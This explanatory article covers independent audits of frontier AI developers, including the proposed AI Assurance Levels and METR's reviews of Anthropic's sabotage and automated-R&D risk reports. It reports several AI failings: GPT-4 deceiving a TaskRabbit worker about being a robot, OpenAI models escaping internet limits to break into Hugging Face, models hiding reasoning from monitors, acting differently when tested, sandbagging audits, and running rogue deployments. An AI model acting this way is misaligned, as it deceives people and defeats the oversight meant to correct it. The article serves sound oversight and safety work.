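# Third-party oversight of frontier AI developers: audits, regulator access and what they cost

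## What third-party oversight of AI developers is

Third-party oversight of AI developers means that people who do not work for an AI company check its safety work. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its day. Several US state laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 training operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs while building the model. A frontier developer is one of the few companies that train such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Far more companies are deployers, which use a frontier model or build products on one without having trained it. Deployers depend on what the developer tells them about the model's dangers.

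For most of the industry's short history, outsiders have had to take the developer's word that its models were safe. The company chose the tests, ran them, and decided whether the results allowed a release and how much to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this arrangement has two weaknesses, even when the company acts in good faith. Close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts and miss things that someone with different training would notice. A company competing for customers also has to judge whether its own product is too dangerous to sell, which puts its safety staff under pressure to narrow the tests or sign off early. An outside reviewer has no launch date to meet but needs access to the developer, and much of the subject of third-party oversight concerns the terms of that access.

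### What developers publish about themselves

Frontier developers describe their safety work in three main kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do when they appear. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, defines a High level of capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI tests its models against it. In these frameworks, companies commit to rather little external evaluation and leave themselves to decide when it is appropriate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as providing for external evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when available and feasible".

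A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* of March 2023, an early example, describes the hazards the company had found, from invented facts to weapons advice, and includes sample answers from before and after its safety work. OpenAI warned that it had hand-picked the samples and that the card was not comprehensive. Developers' reporting has stayed uneven since. As of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mentioned outside testers only in general terms and that details of method were often missing.

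A risk report is a written argument, with supporting evidence, about how much risk a developer's models pose. In one section of its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. Anyone can follow the steps of such an argument, but that doesn't establish that the evidence is as the company describes it. When the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) reviewed that section, Anthropic gave it additional non-public material.

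Suppose one of these documents contains the sentence "We tested this model for help with biological weapons before release." A member of the public has no good way to check it. Developers withhold the testers' questions and the answers that alarmed them because these may be dangerous, and they withhold other details that would help attackers defeat the model's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues accept that much of this secrecy is legitimate. Even if the transcripts were published, it would take a specialist to judge them. Testers who asked GPT-4 about weapons found that its inaccurate answers often looked persuasive.

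The words "before release" also omit internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company. This can begin well before the public gets the model, and some models never go on sale, so nobody outside the company can query them. Such use has already proved dangerous. Charnock and colleagues recount that OpenAI models in internal testing in 2026 got around their limits on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

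### Evaluation, verification, audit and inspection

People use these words loosely, which can benefit developers because "independently audited" sounds better than "an outside group had access to the model for two weeks". The sentence about biological weapons helps distinguish the terms.

An **evaluation** is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. It produces findings about the model but does not show whether the company's statement is true. For GPT-4, testers chose a set of questions about weapons and researched them with both the model and ordinary search engines. Using GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. The testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances, and its answers became vaguer or less accurate when they asked for instructions in several steps. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*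 (2025) describes a panel of specialists who tested two later products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, by working from start to finish through biological scenarios they had devised. They used a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, including harmful ones, because refusals would have hidden what the model could answer. They then scored how much it would help a novice and how much it would help an expert like themselves.

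**Verification** is a check of whether a specific claim by a developer is true. If a developer says outside experts tested "this model", a verifier asks for records showing who ran the tests, on what date and on which version. OpenAI's outside experts worked with early versions of GPT-4 and precursors of the launch version, while OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, days before the release. Whether the outside experts tested "this model" depends on how close a precursor has to be to the launch version. Confirming such a claim may also leave the public no better off, since a test of five easy questions would make it true. Brundage and colleagues found little verification at the end of 2025, partly because companies' claims were too vague for anyone to confirm.

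An **audit** is an independent examination of a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The criteria may come from the developer's own safety framework, the law or good industry practice. When a developer reports a biological test, for example, the auditor asks whether the framework required one and whether the test fitted the threat the framework described. If the results were bad, the auditor also asks what the company did about them, who approved the release, and whether anyone repeated the test after engineers changed the model. The auditor may find that the developer's statement about the test is true but that the company still breached its own policy. Without criteria, an auditor could check only whether claims are true, and a company that claimed only to have "thought about safety" would pass.

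A regulatory **inspection** is an examination by officials who have a legal power to enter premises or demand records. Charnock and colleagues point to US laws that provide for on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production. An inspector may run the same tests as an evaluator and read the same files as an auditor, possibly with less skill. Unlike an evaluator, though, an inspector can start legal proceedings if the company is unwilling to hand over records, such as those on biological testing.

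### Who does the overseeing

Nonprofit evaluators have done the best-known work so far. METR measures what models can do on their own over long tasks, and Apollo Research is known for tests of scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims. Developers grant these evaluators access by contract and can end it by not signing another. METR has been open about how this affects its work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and other non-public information, and none had the right to approve the public text. But any of the four could have withdrawn partway without the public being told, and each could delete its own non-public information from the report. METR had a fairly high threshold for disputing deletions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and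 that mattered little to its conclusions.

Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required outside assessors to get written approval before publishing their findings, and treated the outputs of any unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and says that no payment depends on the result. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts model access and free usage from the companies it studies.

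Developers already pay commercial auditors to check their conventional information security against established standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Few commercial auditors yet assess the dangers particular to frontier models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the workforce dedicated to this is probably a few hundred people, mostly in nonprofits and government-backed institutes. The client decides whether to give a commercial auditor access and can replace it with a more agreeable one. A law can require developers to have an auditor but still leave the hiring to them. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires large frontier developers to retain a third party every year to audit their compliance.

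Government testing bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine models before release. Developers give them access voluntarily and can withdraw it, and the governments that fund them can close them or give them other work. These bodies have had deeper access than most outsiders. In some pilots it included internal documents and the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Brundage and colleagues credit the two bodies with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

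Regulators with legal powers don't need a developer's permission to examine it. A statute gives them access, as the EU's AI Act does for the European Commission, and only a court or a legislature can take it away. But they may lack staff who understand the models. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to follow such a fast-moving field, and they dislike giving one institution all the power of oversight. They propose that private auditors examine developers while public authorities set the standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones. This division of labour is reasonable, but some of the group work at METR, Apollo Research or the testing company UL Solutions, so they are partly arguing for their own line of work. METR's experience also suggests that auditors find it hard to criticise a company bluntly when they need its goodwill.

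### From GPT-4 to the audit laws

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, and it eventually engaged more than fifty. One group came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that wanted to know whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. It then gave the model tasks it would need to complete to do so, including carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and setting up a language model on a new server. In one exercise, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment.

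ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had the final version, which was released to the public. The final version could handle longer texts and solve problems better, and weakness in these two areas was part of what had limited the earlier versions.

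METR began as ARC's evaluation team and appears under its old name, ARC Evals, on the title page of *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). When people began to describe its work on GPT-4 and a similar exercise on Anthropic's Claude as audits, METR published a correction. It explained that the tests were informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, that it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and that there was no formal expectation that the findings would affect a release.

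AI companies published the first safety frameworks in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing one. METR later counted twelve that had done so. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, worked with successive snapshots of the model from early March to late June 2024. GPT-4 had far fewer outside testers, but OpenAI still chose the testers for GPT-4o and decided what they could see. METR's model evaluations show a similar dependence on developers. METR lists fifteen reports between March 2023 and September 2026, and it produced twelve of them in partnership with the developer. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

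From late 2025 outsiders began to examine the companies as well as the models. METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks inside Anthropic as an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works on the developer's premises or systems. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. The chief executives of both companies have since promised more reviews of this kind. Legal duties have also come in, through the yearly audit in Illinois and a European code of practice whose signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate their models.

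This access does not guarantee that the outsider learns enough for others to believe its verdict, or that anything becomes safer. Oversight can achieve one without the other. OpenAI wrote frankly about the limits of ARC's test, but nobody had committed to act on the result. A government tester may get a serious fault repaired but be unable to tell the public what it was. Brundage and colleagues have proposed four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can support. They judged that the best work done by the end of 2025 reached the lowest level.

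## A proposal for full audits: the four AI Assurance Levels

The paper that proposes these levels has more than forty authors, who do not all endorse every claim in it. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy chief who has since founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), he describes AVERI as a think tank and suggests that existing accounting and testing firms, or start-ups, could carry out the audits.

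### What the auditor would examine

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four categories of risk. Intentional misuse is deliberately using a model to do harm, such as a cyberattack or a large fraud. Unintended system behaviour is when a model does something neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as permanently deleting critical files. Brundage and colleagues also put loss of human control in this category, even when the model is coherently pursuing its own goals. Information security covers theft and tampering, especially of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. Emergent social phenomena are harms, such as emotional dependence, that arise from people's interactions with a model when nobody has misused it and it hasn't malfunctioned.

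To test the list, the authors checked it against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a log of harms involving AI. The four categories covered everything except cases that involved no frontier model, such as self-driving cars, and cases that did little damage. This is only modest support, because the catastrophes that most worry the authors have not happened yet and so are not in the log. The list also leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills as they rely on machines to think for them.

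An auditor would look for these risks in the company's digital systems, computing hardware and governance. The digital systems are the models and the software around them, including filters and security controls. The hardware matters because an unannounced training run has to use chips, and a company that can't account for its chips may not know what its staff are doing. Governance includes who approves a release, how the company handles incidents and whether its staff habitually cut corners.

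Brundage and colleagues prefer to audit the whole company because a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the rest. They call this an abstraction error. A developer runs many models at once, and the one it sells may be well controlled while an internal research model has wider permissions. Even if the model stays the same, an engineer can connect it to a new tool or loosen a filter the week after the test. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still help someone who splits the task into innocent-looking pieces. Good security on the public product also does little if the weights are stored on a badly protected server, since a thief can run them without the safeguards.

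### The levels one by one

The proposal has levels because nobody can check a whole company in three weeks. The level describes the audit rather than the company, so an auditor could reach AAL-3 and conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

**AAL-1** gives limited assurance. The auditor spends between a few weeks and a few months on one system. It queries several versions of the model through an API (the interface through which other software uses a model), reads the chain of thought, and turns safety filters on and off. The company supplies an organisation chart, written statements about how it trained the model, and a little non-public material about the system. The auditor also interviews a few key staff, and takes most of what they and the company say at face value. This can reveal a dangerous ability that standard tests bring out, or an obvious gap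 between a company's policy and its paperwork, but not whether people actually do what the paperwork says. In the proposal's sample conclusion, the auditor found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice because they knew of no higher-level audits when they wrote. Most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user, and the few with more rarely had it for longer than a few weeks. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They concede that work this limited would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other fields.

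**AAL-2** gives moderate assurance and takes months at least. The auditor examines one or more systems and the company's wider practices, and bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It reads the unredacted safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, samples the logs, interviews staff in several departments and confirms that the model under test is the one in use. It still assumes that the parts it sampled resemble the rest and that nobody is actively deceiving it. It can report that it reproduced the company's results and that the company followed its own release procedure. An AAL-2 audit can catch negligence and cherry-picked results but would probably miss a sophisticated fraud.

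The proposal made AAL-2 the near-term goal for the leading companies, loosely defined as those that have produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. According to the proposal, AAL-2 would be possible by early to mid-2026, but it still needed agreed methods and better protection for trade secrets.

**AAL-3** gives high assurance. The lead auditor stays for several years and can investigate any system or decision in the company. It sees weights and training data and reviews major training runs and releases as they happen, while automated monitoring alerts it to changes. This level of assurance depends on the monitoring working and on at least one of the auditors involved being honest and competent. The lead auditor could then conclude that the company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size. According to the proposal, someone who expected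 the company to exploit every opening would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

**AAL-4** is meant to satisfy that sceptic. The auditor assumes that a rich and determined company will cheat wherever it can, and checks continuously. The standard comes from arms control, and its intended uses include confirming that the United States and China are both complying with a safety agreement. Several separately chosen teams work from logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace and from hardware that produces signed records of what it is running. They can also inspect sites without notice. The auditor still has to trust well-studied cryptography and hope that nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat. It could conclude that the company kept to its restrictions, even after allowing for attempts to evade them.

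Neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. AAL-3 would need far better records of computing use than companies keep, and much of the technology for AAL-4 is still at the research stage. For example, researchers have run tests in which the evaluator and the company keep their secrets from each other, but only on small models not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. These dates look optimistic, and readiness in 2027 would only allow an AAL-3 engagement to begin, which would then last for years. They also estimated, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

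### One claim at three levels

Suppose a developer claims that a monitor reads everything its internal coding model does and keeps the model off the open internet. In fact, a manager exempted one team from the monitor for two weeks to meet a deadline, and another group is quietly running an older copy of the model with no monitor.

At AAL-1 the company lets the auditor query the coding model and gives it an overview of the monitor. The auditor asks for the written policy on internal use and a signed statement that the monitor covers every internal user, and interviews the person who runs the monitor. It then tries to make the model fetch an outside web page or smuggle out a file, first with the monitor on and then with it off. If the monitor stops every attempt, the auditor can report that it found no way past the monitor in three weeks, on the version it received. It must rely on the company's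 statement that the monitor is on everywhere, and would learn of the exemption or the older copy only if somebody revealed it by accident.

At AAL-2 the auditor asks for the list of exemptions and the emails approving them, past incident reports, a sample of the monitor's logs, and records of how much computing power each team used. It interviews the engineers who use the model and the security staff who control the network, as well as the monitor's owner. It repeats some of the company's own tests and compares the model's statistical signature with that of the model the engineers are using. The auditor now has a fair chance of finding the exemption, either as a two-week gap in the logs or because an engineer complains about it. It could then report that the monitor worked as described in the areas it sampled, with one breach of policy. It could still miss the older copy of the model if the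 group running that copy has kept it off every list the auditor samples from.

At AAL-4 the auditor starts from the signed hardware records instead of the company's lists. It adds up what every chip has been doing and looks for unexplained computing power, which is how it would probably find the older copy. A second team repeats the work independently. Inspectors arrive at the data centre at short notice and question the staff, and any employee who reports unexplained computing can claim a reward. Other specialists try to fool the verification system, and some take sample chips apart to look for tampering. If all these checks found nothing, the auditor could say that no unmonitored copy of any significant size was running, whether or not the company had tried to hide one.

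### Access to the company's records and staff

An appendix by Brundage and colleagues lists, in six groups, more than thirty kinds of access that a company could give auditors. No single audit would need all of them.

| Kind of access | Examples | What it helps the auditor check |
|---|---|---|
| System access | The model as users get it, a version with few safeguards, permission to fine-tune, the weights | What the model can do, and how much the safeguards hold back |
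| System information | System prompts, training documents, internal test results, logs, records of computing use | Whether the company ran the tests it reports, and on which model |
| Governance and process | Board minutes, approval emails, earlier compliance reviews, signed statements, formal interviews, casual conversations | Who approved a decision and what they knew |
| Operations and context | Attendance at meetings, step-by-step walkthroughs of a workflow, staff messages about safety events | Whether daily practice matches the policy |
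| External feedback | User complaints, vulnerability reports, letters from researchers and regulators | Whether the company left out problems it had heard about |
| Public information | System cards, regulatory filings, published research, press coverage | Whether public claims fit the internal record |

Companies have good reason to worry about this list, since a careless auditor could leak the weights or the details of a safeguard. The authors suggest that auditors work on company premises or on secured company devices, and that different auditors see different parts of the sensitive material. They also want the auditor's tests hidden from the company, which could otherwise train its model to pass them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

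Much of this material would be easier to find in a company that already audited itself. An internal audit function is a team that checks the company's own controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers it is checking. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes such a team as a complement to outside evaluation. The team can examine the most sensitive material without sending it outside, and can check a year later whether managers made the fixes they promised. Gomez, Buick and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement in which an in-house chief audit executive brings in outside specialists for specific jobs. The outsiders could then rely on answers that internal auditors had already checked.

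How far an external auditor can rely on internal audit files depends on the level. Gomez and colleagues note that METR's review of the sabotage report rested mainly on Anthropic's responses to a list of detailed assumptions, and that METR did not inspect most of the underlying sensitive evidence. Such a review is enough for AAL-1. At AAL-2, the external auditor could use the internal audit files to decide where to look but would have to repeat some of the work. Brundage and colleagues do not think an internal team is independent enough to give credible assurance by itself. Tidy files can also be misleading. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies in 2017 when attackers got in through a known, unpatched flaw.

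### When a finding expires

A developer can change a model's settings the day after an audit ends. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to include the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the model. If one of these changes materially, the oversight body or the auditor would flag or downgrade the finding until someone had reviewed it. Auditors would revisit areas that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year and carry out extra reviews after a training run, a release or a serious incident. Software would monitor the settings that change daily.

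Deciding what counts as material is difficult. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new review. They also cite a 2024 estimate that major models came out roughly every 110 days, so an AAL-2 audit that took four months could easily end with a verdict on a model that the company had already replaced. Its findings about how the company makes decisions would last longer, which is another reason to audit the organisation. More frequent audits would only partly help, because each one takes up the time of the safety staff whose work it is checking. Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly or half-yearly audits for the riskiest areas. For sudden problems, they suggest a six-to-eight-week review that gives only limited assurance.

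### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A developer that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one, a practice known as auditor-shopping. A fixed fee does not solve this, because the auditor may still hope for another contract or early access to the next model.

Brundage and colleagues propose starting with rules familiar from finance. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the developer and observe a waiting period before moving between an audit firm and a developer. Lead auditors would own no shares in the developer they audit, and their firms would not sell it consulting. Standard contract terms would stop developers from seeking out the auditor that accepts the least access. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has published its first standard, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment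 that depends on the result.

One of these rules, the limit on how much of an audit firm's fees can come from a single client, fits the industry badly. In finance, concerns typically arise at 10% or 15%. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist auditor could hardly stay below that, and the authors suggest that the limit may have to be higher. AI auditors would then depend on their clients more than financial auditors are allowed to.

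A more radical remedy is to have someone other than the audited company pay. The proposal lists insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy and large business customers as possible payers. It recommends none of them yet, because there is little evidence beyond a few studies, such as an experiment with the auditors of polluting firms in India. It calls for progress by the end of 2026. Under its scheme, an AAL-3 auditor could not take any of its fee from the company.

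The paper favors insurers most, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. But an insurer loses no more than the policy limit, so it has less reason to care about a disaster far larger than that. The paper also says insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Two of its authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed its own insurance standard for AI and, according to Fortune, helps to fund AVERI. This is a reason to want evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the idea wrong. Changing who pays for audits also solves little if the developer still picks the auditor.

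Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the nonprofit corporation that inspects and disciplines the firms auditing American public companies. An equivalent for AI would set standards, accredit auditors, and fine those that do poor work and revoke their credentials. It could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and seeing whether it reached the same conclusion. As a private body, it could pay more than a government can, but governments would approve its standards. To keep the industry from capturing it, a significant share of its board would come from outside both AI and auditing. However, PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly complained of box-checking in financial audits, so it is evidently easier for such a body to detect the problem than to fix it.

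### Standards, box-ticking and deception

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier models. Evaluators disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability, and a test may find nothing only because the testers didn't try hard enough. Brundage and colleagues propose setting general goals for audits and letting the methods change with the technology. Meanwhile, auditors could at least check whether each company follows the law and its own policies.

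That answers half of the objection. An auditor doesn't need settled science to establish whether a company ran the test it promised in its policy, or whether a manager overrode the result. But an auditor who can't answer the scientific question of whether that test would have caught a dangerous model can certify only that the company followed its procedure. Early audits will probably reveal more about how careful and honest the companies are than about how dangerous their models are.

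Any audit system can turn into box-ticking, because companies learn to satisfy the checklist. The proposal would let auditors choose their own measures, widen the inquiry when they find something odd, and attack the safeguards as a hired hacker would. But this freedom makes results hard to compare, and a developer can choose the auditor whose methods suit it. The proposal acknowledges this tension and suggests, among other things, measuring how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, which would at least show how much the result depends on the choice of auditor.

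Deception is the hardest of these problems. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 are not meant to rule it out, and even financial auditors, with far more experience, have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. An auditor has to know that it has seen everything relevant, but the company controls what there is to see. Brundage and colleagues propose rewards for whistleblowers, a full account of computing power, and cryptographic proofs that would let a company prove a fact about its model without revealing anything else. The model might also deceive the auditor by deliberately doing badly on a test. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could scheme in very sophisticated ways to undermine an audit.

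These tools would work better against some kinds of cheating than others. A secret training run needs many chips for a long time, so a complete account of computing power should expose it. Copying the weights onto a USB stick, an example from the paper, needs almost no computing power. To catch an employee doing that, the auditor would depend on the data centre's physical security and on a colleague willing to report it.

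## Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, 2025 to 2026

In the simplest form of outside review, a developer shows an outsider the full text of its written safety argument, including the parts it will keep from the public, and the outsider publishes an opinion on whether the argument holds. METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments this way since August 2025. Brundage and colleagues count the first of these reviews as an AAL-1 audit.

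### What the reviewer reads and asks

The appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) has the fullest account of the procedure. On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft of its report, together with the cuts it planned for the public version. The team could discuss the draft with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel but, at first, not with most of their colleagues. Anthropic also shared a parallel review by its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. It allowed METR to talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model.

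METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which METR's conclusions would depend. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. The assumptions included that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability, that METR was reading the model's raw chain of thought and not a summary, and that training had never penalised the model for reasoning about deception. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees see the answers. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account broadly matched the company's.

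Anthropic's answers led METR to ask how the company knew that its monitors (software that looks for bad behaviour) were accurate, and what it had done about a "deceptive AI" persona that appeared in early versions of the model. METR also asked how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Anthropic supplied estimates, but METR could not directly verify them. When METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report, Anthropic said it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage.

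A company determined to deceive its reviewer could probably get through this procedure, because it selects the documents and writes the answers, and a single interview is a weak check on either. The checklist still makes deception riskier, since the company has to put specific statements in writing where its own staff may see that they are false. The procedure works much better for catching mistakes made by an honest company.

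Anthropic also asked METR to judge its redactions, the passages it removed from the report before publication. METR used four criteria:

- **Scope:** how much the company removed, and what kind of information it was.
- **Justification:** whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons the company gives in public.
- **Balancing test:** whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
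- **Materiality:** whether the missing text matters to any of the reviewer's disagreements with the report.

In the pilot, Anthropic removed technical details, such as how it filters training data, and marked each gap. METR thought this reasonable but recommended a public summary of one redacted point, the evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. Anthropic added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power. The estimate is still not public, but readers now know that METR saw it and considered it relevant.

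These criteria apply only to the text of the report. For its next review, METR also received information in private messages and did not assess whether Anthropic should have published each piece. A company could therefore leave an awkward fact out of its report and tell the reviewer privately, without having to justify a redaction.

Finally, Anthropic checked METR's text under a non-disclosure agreement. The two sides had an informal understanding that the check was to catch confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions. Anthropic changed nothing, and METR published the review on 28 October 2025.

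### Sabotage risk in the first two reviews

The pilot report assessed the risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, it might plant a flaw in a program or tamper with the data that will train its successor. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Its main reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable on long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

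METR agreed with the conclusion but had doubts about the second reason. Anthropic's staff and monitors look for bad intentions partly by reading the chain of thought. If training penalises a model whenever it writes down a bad intention, the model may learn to leave the intention out and act on it anyway. Anthropic first answered on the checklist that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report.

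This is the reviews' best example of an outsider improving what a company knew about its own model. It required a precise question and a company willing to go back and check, but no special access. METR still thought that Opus 4 could in theory be doing what it called "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, which would leave little trace in the chain of thought, but considered this unlikely given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

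An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic addressed many of these, so the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. Anthropic also suggested steps it intended to take to reduce training pressure on the reasoning of future models. METR found these steps promising, but recorded no new test that Anthropic ran because of the review.

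The second review took less time. Anthropic shared its draft risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 with METR on 11 February 2026. METR asked about more than two dozen points and sent back a critique on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR reviewed both versions and recommends that readers use its review of the first.

METR reviewed the 3 March version in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. One of its two main objections was about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with bad aims could behave well whenever it noticed a test, and METR expected Opus 4.6 could recognise Anthropic's artificial scenarios. METR had made a similar complaint about the pilot report. It now rated itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely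 to be able to hide bad aims from the company's tests.

The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five at first answered that Opus 4.6 could likely be made into a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months, or that this was already possible. All five changed their minds when Anthropic followed up with them, so in the final results none of the 16 believed it. METR was concerned that the follow-up had pressured the five.

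By this time, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks with no major incident and no sign of a dramatic new ability. METR acknowledged it would have been less confident in its conclusion without this evidence. This reasoning is sensible, but it means the review would have been less useful if Anthropic had needed it to decide whether to release the model.

Anthropic's revisions removed two significant and six minor issues from METR's list. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had focused on bad goals arising from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although such goals could also arise at other stages of training. Anthropic also told METR privately about faults in an experiment that tested whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried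 about that skill but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors.

It is harder to show that Anthropic changed anything besides the text of its reports. METR recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% of use to nearly all, and that it find stricter tests than a staff survey. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a detailed appendix on monitoring inside the company and lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. METR had pressed Anthropic on both subjects, but the company's staff may have reached the same view without METR.

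### Automated research in the February 2026 report

METR was harsher in May 2026, when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the risk that its models would automate research and development. It concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that this risk was very low.

Much of Anthropic's evidence again came from a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few participants and answer options that were too coarse, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, METR objected that Anthropic looked only at full automation. A model that greatly speeds up human researchers could already be dangerous, because more powerful models would arrive sooner and leave less time to make them safe.

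Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but since the model's release METR had run its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field of research. METR's previous review had also relied on post-release evidence. Both reassuring verdicts rested partly on information that Anthropic had not used in its argument.

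METR expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report, and wrote a second review that took those changes into account. In that updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found the evidence inadequate. Both documents describe the changes as expected, so they don't show whether Anthropic made them.

### Four companies in one report

Also in May 2026, METR published its Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For this report, METR wrote its own argument rather than reviewing a company's. It assessed the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026 and asked whether AI agents working inside these companies might act against them.

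METR explained in a thread, reposted by backlist as *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, that it had written a private report for each company, and that the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could include in the public report. METR organised its findings around the agents' means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, its main conclusion was that the agents plausibly had all three and could have started small "rogue deployments", in which they run without the company's knowledge or permission, but that these would not have withstood serious countermeasures.

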